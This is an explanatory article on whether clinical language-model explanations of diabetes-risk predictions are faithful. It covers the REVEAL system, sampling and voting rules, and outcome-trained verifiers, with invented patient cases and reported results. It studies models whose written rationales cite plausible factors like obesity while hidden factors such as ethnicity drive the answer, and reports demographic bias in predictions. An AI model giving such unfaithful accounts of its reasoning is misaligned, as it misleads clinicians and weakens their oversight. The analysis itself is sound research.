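# Faithfulness of sampled and verified clinical explanations from language models

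## Plausible, correct, grounded and faithful explanations

Given a patient's clinical notes and a question about them, a language model writes a reply by computing a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, adding one, and repeating until the reply is complete. Researchers now use such models to estimate a patient's risk of disease from the notes in a hospital record. The models are attractive partly because they can write out reasons along with a prediction, while older risk models return only a number. In some recent systems, the model writes several explained predictions for one patient, a second model scores them, and the system uses the scores to pick the answer. The developers of these systems say this improves both interpretability and accuracy. A clinician who reads such an explanation will usually assume it describes what produced the prediction, but it may not.

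Many models write a *chain of thought*, a series of intermediate steps before the final answer. Each word the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so the steps can influence the answer, but they don't have to. *Sampling* means drawing each next word at random according to the model's probabilities, instead of always taking the most likely one. Two runs on the same notes can therefore produce different reasoning and different answers. The output of one run is a *reasoning path*, the explanatory text in it is the *rationale*, and the model that writes the path is the *reasoner*. A *verifier* is another model that developers train to score reasoning paths, for instance by how likely each path's answer is to be right.

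In *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing*, Chaturvedi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) describe REVEAL, a system that predicts whether a patient will soon be diagnosed with type 2 diabetes. A reasoner with eight billion parameters writes ten reasoning paths, a verifier about an eighth of that size scores each from 0 to 1, and a vote among the highest-scoring paths determines the answer. They write that the system works by "inheriting interpretability" from the larger model. Their prompt asks for the prediction before the explanation. Since a language model writes from left to right, the words of the explanation cannot have caused the prediction. They might still describe its cause accurately, as a person can truthfully explain a decision already made.

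### One patient and four properties

Readers easily confuse four properties an explanation can have. An explanation is *plausible* if it convinces a human reader. It is *medically correct* if its claims about disease agree with medical knowledge, whether or not the prediction comes true. It is *grounded* if the patient's record, or a source the explanation cites, supports its claims about the patient. It is *faithful* if it accurately describes what caused the system's prediction.

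In an invented example, a 47-year-old man's notes record a body mass index (BMI) of 34 and a mother with type 2 diabetes. A line at the top of the prompt gives his ethnicity as Hispanic. The model predicts diabetes and adds this rationale: "The patient's BMI of 34 is in the obese range. Obesity promotes insulin resistance and is a major risk factor for type 2 diabetes, so his risk is elevated."

Suppose someone reruns the model on altered versions of the record. The prediction stays "yes" when they delete the BMI, the family history, or both, but becomes "no" when they change only "Hispanic" to "non-Hispanic".

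| Property | What to compare the rationale with | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | The judgement of a human reader | Yes: most physicians would accept it |
| Medically correct | Medical knowledge | Yes: obesity does raise the risk |
| Grounded | The patient's record | Yes: the notes give a BMI of 34 |
| Faithful | What changes the model's prediction | No: ethnicity decided it, and obesity did not |

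No amount of rereading the rationale, the notes or a textbook would expose the fault. Only the reruns do.

An explanation can also have some of the other properties without the rest. One REVEAL rationale copied a glucose level of 106 mg/dL from the chart but listed it under "hypertriglyceridemia", which means high levels of fat in the blood. The endocrinologist who reviewed it marked the passage inaccurate. Another rationale reads smoothly but put a patient with a BMI of 33.4 in "Class 2 obesity", which begins at 35. The endocrinologist also judged this patient to be at high risk, citing the same two factors, obesity and family history, but the patient was in the group without diabetes, according to the hospital's records.

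The REVEAL prompt opens with the patient's age, race, ethnicity and gender, and this demographic line can change predictions, more for some groups than for others. When Chaturvedi and colleagues gave the reasoner only a patient's race, ethnicity or gender, with no clinical evidence, it sometimes assigned higher risk to Black, Hispanic and Asian patients than to White ones. It supported its answers with contradictory statements about which groups have more diabetes. On full notes from a US hospital, including demographic details widened the gap in positive predictions between Black patients and everyone else from 1 to 9 percentage points, while the rate for Hispanic patients stayed 5 points below everyone else's. These group averages cannot show whether the demographic details changed the prediction for a particular patient.

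Ethnicity can be a valid clinical reason. In another case, the same endocrinologist objected that the model had given too little weight to a patient's severe obesity and Hispanic ethnicity. The invented rationale is unfaithful because it hides the factor that determined the model's answer, whether or not that factor is clinically valid.

### Where the distinction comes from

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece by Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), is the standard reference for the distinction between plausible and faithful explanations. They define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects "the true reasoning process of the model". As an example of plausibility without faithfulness, they describe a system in which a separate component learns to write explanations from human-written examples. This training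 rewards text that resembles what people write, whether or not it reflects how the system reached its decision.

Two of their recommendations apply directly to clinical systems. The first is that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would not need the explanation. The second is that the measurement should not use gold labels, which are answers or reasons that humans have marked as right, because an explanation has to account for a model's mistakes as well as its successes. An expert panel that approves a rationale has therefore measured its plausibility and perhaps its correctness, but not its faithfulness.

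Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against inferring faithfulness from better decisions by users. A system might highlight words in the input as its supposed reasons, picking random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would perform better, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the system decided. They call this scenario extreme, but a verifier that favours good-looking rationales when the answer happens to be right could produce a milder version.

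Plausibility also depends on the reader. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) had five physicians and ten laypeople rate three commercial models' replies to 30 health questions from an online forum. The physicians' ratings differed clearly between models, while the laypeople rated all three favourably and about equally. The physicians scored logical consistency, medical accuracy, completeness, urgency and potential harm. Afolabi and colleagues describe these ratings as assessments of faithfulness, but by Jacovi and Goldberg's argument none of these criteria can establish what caused an answer. To investigate causes, Afolabi and colleagues ran separate experiments that altered the models' inputs.

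### Later refinements

Jacovi and Goldberg left "reasoning process" undefined and asked for a graded measure of faithfulness, arguing that any explanation simplifies and will therefore be inaccurate somewhere. Later authors have tried to make the notion more exact.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets four requirements for a faithful explanation. The steps must be causally relevant, so negating a step should change the answer. The answer must depend on the reasoning rather than on some unstated factor. The reasoning must be complete, disclosing every critical cause but not necessarily every internal computation. It must also be sound, meeting the normal standards of good reasoning. The invented rationale is sound but fails the other three requirements. Soundness is a questionable requirement, since a faithful account of a model that reasons badly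 would have to contain bad reasoning. Barez and colleagues concede this but still call the four requirements jointly necessary. Soundness is better treated as a part of correctness.

A more mechanical version appears in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026). For each piece of information that an experimenter inserts into the input, let I equal 1 if the insertion changes the decision and 0 if it does not. Let M equal 1 if the explanation mentions the piece and 0 otherwise. A faithful explanation mentions a factor if and only if the factor had influence, so M should equal I. Applied to the three facts about the invented patient, the bookkeeping gives:

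- ethnicity: I = 1, M = 0
- obesity: I = 0, M = 1
- family history: I = 0, M = 0

Only family history matches. Leaving it out of the rationale was faithful, though a clinician may feel it belonged there. Phi-CCT, an existing measure, is the correlation between I and M over a whole dataset. On these three facts alone it would be −0.5, where perfect agreement gives 1.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) defines an explanation as faithful if people who have read it can better predict the model's answers to similar cases. Someone who read the invented rationale would wrongly expect a "no" for a lean patient with the same background. This definition makes faithfulness a matter of degree, as Jacovi and Goldberg wanted, because an explanation can improve a reader's predictions a little or a lot. It is also more forgiving, since a rationale that omits one cause may still help readers predict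 the answers to most related cases.

In the invented case, all the definitions lead to the same conclusion because the case specifies what caused the prediction. With a real model, researchers have to infer the cause, and different methods can give different answers. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness "an open validation problem" for this reason. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests do not suit explanations that models write about themselves. It also argues for scepticism about these explanations, because a model generates them by the same process as its predictions and has no separate access to information about that process.

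The meaning of "faithfulness" also varies across clinical papers. *EviGen* (2026), which describes a system for writing clinical rationales, reports a "faithfulness rate", meaning the share of rationales that pass a judge's check for consistent reasoning. This check doesn't establish what caused the prediction, so the invented rationale could pass it. *Agentic LLM reasoning in pediatric diabetes outcome prediction from multimodal medical records* (2026) tests the grounding of explanations from its system, CEDAR, by tracing the values in them back to the chart. A separate experiment then tests whether those values "drive the prediction or merely decorate it".

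### What a clinician does with the reasons

When a prediction comes with reasons, a clinician can check them and overrule the prediction if they are wrong. This works only if the stated reasons are the ones that determined the prediction. Suppose the invented patient has lost 25 kilograms since the last note. The clinician sees that the rationale relies on an outdated weight and discards the prediction, although the weight had no effect on it. Or suppose a clerk entered the wrong ethnicity at registration, and that error decided the prediction. Nothing in the rationale would lead the clinician to look for it. Counting ethnicity twice is a harder mistake to notice. A clinician who believes the model considered only obesity may raise the estimate because the patient is Hispanic, when the model has already taken ethnicity into account.

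A correct and grounded rationale is enough for checking one answer against independent medical evidence, even if it is unfaithful. Barez and colleagues discuss the view that a textbook justification of a correct diagnosis has value even if the model copied the answer from similar cases in its training data, because a doctor can use the justification to verify the diagnosis. Risk prediction offers less scope for such checks, because the outcome lies in the future and the listed factors only make it more or less likely. Clinicians also have to judge for which patients the model will go wrong, and for that they need to know what actually caused its predictions.

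Many researchers assume that a model's written reasoning is a true account of its computation. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought reasoning, and found that 21.7% relied on this assumption. Among the medical papers, whose classification they checked further, 14 of 35 did.

Clinician review is also central to US regulation. Clinical decision support software falls outside the legal definition of a medical device if it meets four criteria. The fourth is that the software must be intended to let health professionals "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), nonbinding guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration issued on January 29, recommends that developers meet this criterion by identifying the inputs, describing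 in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm, and flagging missing or unexpected data. The agency adds that clinicians benefit from seeing how the software's logic applied to the individual patient. It does not consider software for urgent decisions to meet the fourth criterion, because such decisions leave too little time for review and strengthen automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions.

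If a patient's ethnicity determined a model's output but the rationale cites weight, the clinician is given the wrong basis to review. According to the guidance, some developers may need usability tests to show that they meet the criterion. These tests can show that clinicians understand an explanation, but they would not reveal that the rationale citing weight was invented.

### Whose decision?

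So far, the invented patient's prediction has come from one model and one reasoning path, and "what caused the prediction" has had one meaning. Now a system like REVEAL assesses him. The reasoner writes ten paths, and seven of them predict diabetes because of the ethnicity field. The verifier gives its highest scores to paths that discuss BMI, because such paths tended to be right in its training data. A vote among the top-scoring paths returns "yes", and the clinician sees the rationale about obesity from one of them.

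Most of the paths leaned towards "yes" because of the patient's ethnicity, and these paths counted over others because the verifier gives higher scores to a certain kind of text. In REVEAL, the verifier also reads the line with the patient's race and ethnicity, so the same field can affect the result a second time. The sentence about obesity had no effect on the prediction in its own path, but the verifier read it and may have raised the path's score because of it. The sentence may then have helped to settle the final answer, though not for the medical reason it gives.

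When a reasoner, a verifier and a vote jointly produce an answer, an explanation could describe the reasoner's decision or the whole system's. The clinician accepts or overrules the system's final answer, which is a reason to require the explanation to describe what caused that answer. But the reasoner writes the rationale before the verifier scores anything or a vote takes place, so the rationale contains no information about either step.

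## Sampling several reasoning paths and choosing among them

A system that writes ten reasoning paths for one patient needs a rule for turning them into one answer. Developers use several such rules, which can return opposite answers from the same ten paths. Sampling several paths is a form of *test-time scaling*, which means spending more computation when someone uses a model instead of training a larger one. *Seer Self-Consistency* (2025) divides test-time scaling into sequential methods, which extend or revise a single solution, and parallel methods, which generate many solutions and combine them. REVEAL is a parallel method.

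### Drawing the paths

The probabilities from which a language model draws each word come from raw scores, one score z(w) for each possible next word w. A setting called the *temperature*, T, controls how often the model departs from the top-scoring word:

p(w) = exp(z(w)/T) / Σᵥ exp(z(v)/T)

Suppose a model is choosing between two words whose raw scores differ by 1. It picks the higher-scoring word 73% of the time at temperature T = 1, 81% at T = 0.7, and more than 99% at T = 0.2. As T approaches 0, it always picks that word, and ten runs on the same notes produce the same path. Medical studies that sample several paths typically set T between 0.7 and 1.

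A program then extracts the final answer from each path, and the verifier, if the system has one, scores the path.

### Four selection rules

Let path i end in answer aᵢ and have verifier score sᵢ. Let 1[aᵢ = a] equal 1 if path i gives the answer a, and 0 otherwise.

- *Self-consistency*, the plain majority vote, returns the answer a with the largest Σᵢ 1[aᵢ = a]. It needs no verifier.
- *Best-of-N* returns the answer of the single path with the largest sᵢ.
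- The *top-k vote* returns the answer with the largest Σᵢ 1[aᵢ = a], where the sum covers only the k paths with the highest scores.
- The *score-weighted vote* returns the answer with the largest Σᵢ sᵢ · 1[aᵢ = a].

With k = 1 the top-k vote is the same as best-of-N, and with k = N it is the same as self-consistency.

Self-consistency comes from *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, had already sampled 100 solutions to each school mathematics problem and returned the one that a trained verifier ranked highest (best-of-N). Letting several top solutions vote worked better. Voting worked best among the top 3 to 5 of 100 samples, and among about the top 30 of 3,200. With best-of-N, accuracy rose up to 400 samples and then began to fall. Their explanation is that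 a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier ranks highest.

Voting works only if a program can tell when two answers are the same. In free-text diagnoses, "T2DM" and "type 2 diabetes" mean the same thing, but a simple count would treat them as different answers. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) handles this by clustering answers with similar meanings. It compares this with an older method, universal self-consistency, which gives the model a numbered list of all its samples and has it pick the one that agrees best with the rest.

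### Ten paths for one patient

Another invented patient is a 52-year-old woman with a BMI of 24. Her fasting glucose has risen from 96 to 108 mg/dL in three years, her mother has type 2 diabetes, and she had diabetes during a pregnancy. The reasoner writes ten paths.

Six paths end in "low risk" and cite her normal weight, with scores of 0.55, 0.50, 0.45, 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30. Four end in "high risk", each citing a different reason: the rising glucose (0.90), her mother's diabetes (0.80), the diabetes in pregnancy (0.70), and a BMI of 34 (0.20), a misreading of the chart.

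Best-of-N picks a whole path, which includes both a rationale and an answer. The voting rules pick only an answer, so the developer must choose separately which rationale to show. The table assumes that the system shows the highest-scoring path that reaches the winning answer, or any path that reaches it if there is no verifier. The last column gives the result of deleting the displayed path and applying the rule again.

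| Rule | Result | Answer | Rationale shown | Answer without that path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | 6 votes to 4 | Low | Normal weight (any of six paths) | Low, 5 to 4 |
| Best-of-N | Top score 0.90 | High | Rising glucose | High, from the 0.80 path |
| Score-weighted vote | 2.60 to 2.55 | High | Rising glucose | Low, 2.55 to 1.70 |
| Top-3 vote | 3 votes to 0 | High | Rising glucose | High, 2 to 1 |
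| Top-7 vote | 4 votes to 3 | Low | Normal weight (0.55) | Low, 4 to 3 |

The top-k vote is "high" for any k up to 5, tied at 6, and "low" from 7 upwards. This patient's result therefore depends on k, which the developer chose before she arrived.

The path that misread her BMI is decisive in the score-weighted vote. The verifier gave it only 0.20, but without it the "high" side would have 2.40 and lose. The clinician sees a sensible rationale about glucose, but the outcome also depended on a charting error in a hidden path.

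Three numbers could also appear next to the answer. The share of paths that end in "high" is 40%, the weighted share is just over 50%, and the top verifier score is 0.90. If the verifier estimates whether an answer is correct, the 0.90 is not a 90% chance of diabetes, though a hurried reader could mistake it for one.

### When a vote helps

*Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) describes the vote as a Monte Carlo estimate (one made from random samples) of the probability the model assigns to each answer. As the number of samples grows, the vote settles on the answer the model is most likely to give. If each path independently has a 60% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, the majority is right 68% of the time with 5 paths, 75% with 11 and about 98% with 101. If each path has a 40% chance, the majority is right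 32%, 25% and about 2% of the time.

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) calls the second pattern "backfire" and measures it as the change in accuracy between one sample and a vote of 64. For small language models, voting lowered accuracy on most of the hard science problems tested. The level of agreement among a few samples and the model's word-by-word uncertainty both take little compute to measure, but neither identified the problems on which voting would help.

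According to *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025), a reliable vote needs on the order of 1/Δ² samples, where Δ is the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely answers. For a model that outputs "low" with probability 0.6 and "high" with probability 0.4, this is about 25 samples. With only ten, the majority would be "high" 17% of the time and the vote would tie 20% of the time, so repeating the vote on the invented patient's notes could give the opposite answer.

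The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the usual argument for voting, which is that different lines of correct reasoning lead to the same answer, while mistakes lead to many different ones. This suits mathematics, where many wrong answers are possible, but a yes-or-no risk prediction has only one wrong answer, so all mistaken paths agree. Mistakes can also cluster when there are many possible answers. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), a model produced 522 distinct answers to a set of mathematics problems with its reasoning mode off and 339 with it on.

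### Results on medical tasks

*The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models* (Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula, 2026) compared a direct answer, one chain of thought, and a majority vote over five chains on 7,663 multiple-choice medical questions. It tested five of Google's openly available Gemma models, including two trained further on medical data (MedGemma). The table gives the percentage correct, with a margin of error of 1.2 points. Model names include the number of parameters in billions.

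| Model | Direct answer | One chain | Vote of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B | 59.9 | 61.7 | 76.9 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 55.3 | 58.4 | 61.2 |
| MedGemma 4B | 47.2 | 46.6 | 49.2 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 44.1 | 40.2 | 41.7 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 34.6 | 27.7 | 27.3 |

Voting raised the largest medical model's score by 15 points. For the two smallest general models, voting over five reasoning chains did worse than a single direct answer and used roughly fifteen times as much compute.

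The choice of baseline can make a gain look much larger. In another test, Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula gave the models the research abstract that contained the answer to each question. MedGemma 4B scored 73.1% when answering directly, 56.2% with one chain of thought, and 74.3% with the vote. The vote beat one chain by 18 points but direct answering by only 1.2, because using one chain had lowered the score by about 17 points. On 655 questions from Israeli specialist examinations, voting changed the scores of the two largest models by less than the margin of error, and both stayed below the pass mark of 65%.

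Drawing more samples can also soon stop improving accuracy. Huang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *O1 Replication Journey*, took votes of 4 to 32 samples from a 72-billion-parameter model on 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination. Without written reasoning, accuracy went from 74.31% to 74.63%. With a chain of thought, it rose from 79.57% to a peak of 80.44%, then fell to 79.81% as the number of samples increased.

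Byun, Park and colleagues (2026) report the largest gains, in *Test-Time Scaling in Clinical Decision Making*. They applied self-consistency to medical questions and images without a trained verifier, and report consistent improvements of up to 30 percentage points over a single pass. They also derive scaling laws for how performance grows with the number of samples.

Such gains can be uneven, as an earlier paper by the same four researchers shows. In *Test-Time-Scaling for Zero-Shot Diagnosis with Visual-Language Reasoning*, Byun, Park and colleagues (2025) had a model diagnose images by sampling 16 answers and using the share of positive answers as the probability of disease. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the system ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it (0.5 is chance). When the model diagnosed colorectal cancer directly, using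 16 samples raised the AUC only from 0.557 to 0.562. When it first described each image and then diagnosed from the description, using 16 samples raised the AUC from 0.544 to 0.653. Some of this improvement may come from finer ranking rather than better judgement, because a share out of 16 can separate patients who would be tied on a single yes or no.

*Model and Task-Aware Test-Time Scaling Strategies* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest comparison, with more than 5,500 text questions and 7,000 image questions. The researchers first let dozens of models write longer answers. Models without special training in reasoning stopped after 500 to 1,000 tokens (word fragments) even when allowed more, and their accuracy soon levelled off. Most vision-language models, which read images as well as text, also gained little.

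They then compared sequential and parallel methods on two medical reasoning models with seven billion parameters each. Their voting rule divides the number of paths giving an answer by the logarithm of those paths' average length, so shorter solutions count slightly more. On the easiest questions, which came with a research abstract, parallel sampling beat repeated revision, which lowered accuracy. On the hardest examination questions, one model did best with revision alone, while the other performed about equally under every strategy. For medical calculations, both models did best with one long, uninterrupted solution.

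Oh and colleagues separate accuracy from *coverage*, the share of questions for which the correct answer appears somewhere among the samples or revisions. In one model, revision raised coverage but lowered accuracy, so the correct answer appeared for more questions but was the final answer for fewer. For yes-or-no risk predictions, high coverage is almost automatic, because ten random guesses include at least one correct answer 99.9% of the time. Nearly all the difficulty is in choosing among the answers. A good verifier should help with that choice, and *Trust but Verify!* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) cites research in which the advantage of methods with a verifier over those without one grows as computation increases. Oh and colleagues did not test trained verifiers.

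Their last experiment added a false hint to the prompt, presented as another physician's opinion. The models often dropped correct reasoning in favour of the hint, especially when the prompt attributed it to an "expert". More computation restored accuracy on easier questions but left a substantial gap on the hardest ones. Voting averages out random differences between paths, but every path starts from the same prompt, so a misleading line there can push them all in the same direction. The ethnicity field in the previous section's example works the same way.

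Most of these results come from examination questions, which have a settled answer. Forecasting a diagnosis from hospital notes is harder. Chaturvedi and colleagues took a plain vote over ten reasoning paths on notes from a public hospital database. The vote identified 12% of the patients who later developed diabetes, compared with 27% for a single direct answer.

### The case for showing a selected path

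Supporters of these systems can point to three things that they give a clinician and a bare risk number does not. One is a set of reasons in ordinary language, which the clinician can compare with the chart. Byun and colleagues (2025) argue that letting clinicians inspect intermediate outputs could increase their trust, and that written reasoning "reveals the underlying rationale" of a model that would otherwise be a black box.

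If the system calls the invented patient low-risk, the four paths that reached a different conclusion could still remind a clinician to check her glucose trend and pregnancy history. Physicians similarly list several possible diagnoses before settling on one. Clinicians lose this benefit if the system shows only the selected path, as best-of-N normally does.

The verifier's score or the split of the vote also gives the clinician an indication of confidence. Some evidence suggests that the split is related to correctness. Across 7,200 four-option questions, Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula found an average of 2.25 different answers among the five samples when the majority was right and 2.91 when it was wrong. All five samples agreed in 15.3% of the correct cases and only 0.7% of the incorrect ones. Whether agreement also indicates faithfulness is a separate question. In *Does Inference Scaling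 Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026), the effect of voting on faithfulness varied from model to model.

These advantages are real even if the rationale does not describe what caused the answer, but they may be small in practice. The endocrinologist who reviewed a handful of REVEAL's explanations did not change any risk judgements after reading them. Chaturvedi and colleagues take this as a sign that the explanations are not unduly persuasive, but it could equally mean that they are of little use.

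### Why no single path explains a vote

Self-consistency ignores the content of the reasoning when it chooses an answer. The 2022 paper that introduced the method describes "marginalizing out" the reasoning paths, which means adding up the answers over all of them and discarding the text. Cobbe and colleagues also note that their vote among top solutions "considers only the final answer". If ten sampled paths split 6 to 4, deleting their rationales afterward would not change the plain vote. In a top-k or weighted vote, the text can affect the result only through the verifier's score.

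The system answered "low risk" because six of ten paths reached that answer and the rule follows the majority. A rationale about normal weight may accurately explain why one path reached "low", but it cannot explain why "low" won, because it contains nothing about the other nine paths. As the last column of the earlier table shows, removing the displayed path would change the answer only under the weighted vote, where the result depended on that path and three others.

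Paths that reach the winning answer may support it with different reasons. In the top-3 vote, all three paths conclude that the patient is at high risk, but each gives a different reason. If each path also describes the other two reasons as unimportant, then every reason is rejected by two of the three paths, even though the conclusion is unanimous. Appeal courts face the same problem when three judges allow an appeal on three separate grounds and no single ground has majority support. A system that shows only the rationale about glucose presents one path's reason as the reason for the whole decision.

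A displayed path can be representative. All six "low" paths cite normal weight, so any of them fairly represents the majority's stated rationale. A system could also report that six of ten paths predicted low risk and that all six mentioned weight. This would describe the vote accurately but would not establish whether weight caused the six answers, since six paths can repeat the same rationale and share the same hidden cause.

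Best-of-N takes its answer and rationale from the same path, but the system selects that path because it outscored nine others. The rationale could therefore faithfully describe how the reasoner reached "high" and still leave out why the system preferred this path to the six that ended in "low".

Another option is to have a model read all the paths and decide. In one version of CEDAR, the system for children with diabetes, a "meta-reasoner" receives three reasoning chains with their probabilities and returns a single probability. It is instructed to weigh agreement and disagreement among the chains instead of averaging. If such a model also explained its decision, the explanation could refer to the whole set of chains. But a language model would have written that explanation too, so its faithfulness would also need to be tested.

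A faithful explanation of a vote has to describe how the patient's record affects the whole set of paths. One way to measure this effect is to change the record and sample again. Suppose that deleting the glucose values raises the share of "low" paths from 60% to 80%. With ten paths for each version of the record, the standard error of that difference is about 20 points, so the change could easily be chance. With 100 paths for each version, it falls to about 6 points, and the effect of glucose becomes clear. The larger sample takes ten times as much computation, and the resulting explanation describes all 200 paths together but does not appear in any of them.

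## Verifiers trained on whether the prediction was right

A verifier's scores depend on the labels it was trained on. The easiest labels to produce come from final answers, because nobody has to read the rationales. Developers sample reasoning paths for cases with known answers, label a path "correct" if its answer matches, and train a model to predict the label. This model is called an *outcome-supervised verifier*, and REVEAL uses one.

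### From school mathematics to medical questions

Cobbe and colleagues set out the method in 2021. They briefly trained a language model on 7,500 school mathematics problems and had it write 100 solutions to each. They labelled each solution correct or incorrect by its final number, and trained a verifier on the labelled solutions. When trained on all the problems, a 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model without one. *V-STaR* (2024) writes this kind of training set as triples of a problem, a candidate solution and a yes-or-no label.

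Cobbe and colleagues acknowledged that some solutions labelled correct had reached the right number through flawed reasoning. When they had few training problems, the verifier brought no benefit, and they think this is because it memorised the right answers before it could learn what correct reasoning generally looks like. They also found that a large solver with a small verifier did much better than a small solver with a large verifier, and infer that the verifier may often rely on "relatively coarse heuristics" instead of checking solutions thoroughly. However, in one of their handpicked examples, a verifier gave a low score to a solution with the right answer and faulty reasoning, so a verifier trained only on final answers can still respond to the reasoning.

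*MedAdapter* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to medical questions. Its small verifier, with 110 million parameters, reads the question, the reasoning and the answer, and picks the best of eight reasoning paths. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, it raised the accuracy of a seven-billion-parameter model from 16% to 63%, while a majority vote reached 18%. The right answer was evidently often among the eight paths but seldom the most common answer. Stronger models gained much less. On questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination (MedQA), the verifier raised GPT-4's accuracy from 83.90% to 84.13%, while a majority vote reached 84.05%.

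Enlarging the verifier to as many as 2.7 billion parameters brought little or no improvement, which fits the idea that it relies on coarse heuristics. Shi and colleagues suggest that scoring depends more on understanding language than on writing it, and that small models may suit small training sets. They also found that the verifier's scores agreed fairly well with human preferences on 100 examples, which is evidence only about plausibility.

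### How REVEAL trains its verifier

REVEAL uses outcome labels to forecast whether a patient will later be diagnosed with type 2 diabetes. Chaturvedi and colleagues built two datasets from past hospital notes. One covers 3,332 patients from a private US hospital, with 712 in the test set. The other covers 5,802 patients from MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records from Boston, with 291 in the test set. About half the patients in each test set were later diagnosed with the disease, and the researchers matched them with patients of similar age, gender and race who were not.

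The researchers used Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters as the reasoner, without further training. For each training patient, it receives the last two notes and the demographic line and generates five predictions, each with an explanation. A prediction is labeled "correct" if it agrees with the hospital's records and "incorrect" otherwise.

The researchers kept only patients whose five paths included both answers, which left 5,550 paths from the private hospital and 9,180 from MIMIC-IV. If each remaining patient contributed five paths, they kept 1,110 of 2,620 training patients in the first dataset and 1,836 of 5,511 in the second, so the reasoner gave the same answer all five times for most patients.

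The verifier is Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters. It takes the same notes and demographic line, followed by one reasoning path, and outputs a single word, "correct" or "incorrect". The path's score is the probability of "correct" divided by the combined probability of the two words. The researchers trained the verifier with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a model's original weights and trains a small set of added ones, here about 850,000, or 0.07% of the total. For a new patient, the reasoner generates ten paths, and a vote among the highest-scoring ones decides the prediction.

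The researchers held back 5% of the paths as a validation set to monitor training. The verifier's accuracy on these paths rose from 43.2% to 84.9% for the private hospital and from 58.8% to 67.5% for MIMIC-IV.

The 84.9% figure is suspiciously high. For a yes-or-no question, judging whether an answer is correct is the same task as predicting the outcome. A verifier that accepts a "yes" or rejects a "no" is in effect predicting diabetes. Yet the whole REVEAL system was right for only 65% of the private hospital's test patients, and the best system in the paper was right for 68%.

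The way the researchers split the data could explain much of the gap. They describe a random split that balanced the two labels, but do not mention keeping each patient's paths together. If they split path by path, most validation paths came from patients who also had labelled paths in the training set, and the verifier could have memorized those patients' outcomes. The demographic matching may also have contributed, because it removes most of the advantage of using demographic details from the test set. Before matching, a simple model that used only those details reached an AUC of 73.4% on the private data.

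Training the verifier took 30 hours on one high-end graphics processor, plus about 30 seconds per patient to write the five paths. Assessing a new patient takes about 62 seconds, compared with 6 seconds for a single explained prediction.

### Accuracy with and without reasons

Chaturvedi and colleagues also trained the one-billion-parameter model to predict diabetes directly from the notes, without an explanation. This classifier takes 0.2 seconds per patient. In the table, recall is the percentage of future diabetes patients that a system identified. Precision is the share of a system's predictions for a group that are right. F1 combines recall and precision for each group, then averages the results for patients with and without diabetes.

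| System | Private: AUC | F1 | Recall | MIMIC-IV: AUC | F1 | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B reasoner, one answer | 57.7 | 57.0 | 53.9 | 53.7 | 51.0 | 27.2 |
| 8B reasoner, vote of ten | 55.6 | 55.5 | 50.3 | 52.1 | 43.4 | 12.2 |
| REVEAL | 58.0 | 65.2 | 61.0 | 53.1 | 51.6 | 36.1 |
| 1B classifier, no reasons | 65.1 | 61.6 | 78.9 | 64.4 | 59.2 | 46.9 |

The verifier clearly improved on the plain vote. Compared with a single answer, REVEAL also raised F1 by 8 points on the private data. On MIMIC-IV, it correctly flagged 9 percentage points more of the patients who later developed diabetes, but wrongly flagged 12.5 percentage points more of those who did not, so F1 hardly changed.

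The classifier's AUC and recall were significantly higher than REVEAL's on both datasets. REVEAL's F1 was significantly lower than the classifier's on MIMIC-IV and higher on the private data, but the difference on the private data was not statistically significant.

The reported AUC of 58.0% on the private data probably understates REVEAL's performance. The AUC of a yes-or-no answer equals the average of the recall in the two groups, which is 65.3% for REVEAL, so the reported figure must come from another score that ranks patients less well than REVEAL's own answers do. The classifier's average recall is 62.6% on the private data, slightly below REVEAL's, but on MIMIC-IV the classifier gets 59.9% and REVEAL 53.1%. REVEAL is therefore not consistently more accurate than the classifier, which is about 300 times faster, and the main reason to use REVEAL is its explanations.

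The most accurate system in the paper, HiTGNN, writes no explanations either. It is a neural network that works on a graph of the medical events in the notes and their order in time. It reached an AUC of 72.2% on the private data and 67.5% on MIMIC-IV.

### What the endocrinologist and the demographic tests found

The endocrinologist who reviewed REVEAL first judged each patient's risk from the same two notes, then read the explanation and judged again. In the four cases Chaturvedi and colleagues describe, the endocrinologist was right in three and REVEAL in one, according to the hospital's records. The researchers chose the cases to illustrate agreement and disagreement, so the tally is not an estimate of accuracy.

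In the case that both got right, the patient was a Black woman with high blood pressure and high cholesterol. The rationale cited these conditions, her age and her ethnicity, and the endocrinologist gave the same reasons. The rationale also counted her cholesterol drug as a sign of risk, although it had already counted her high cholesterol.

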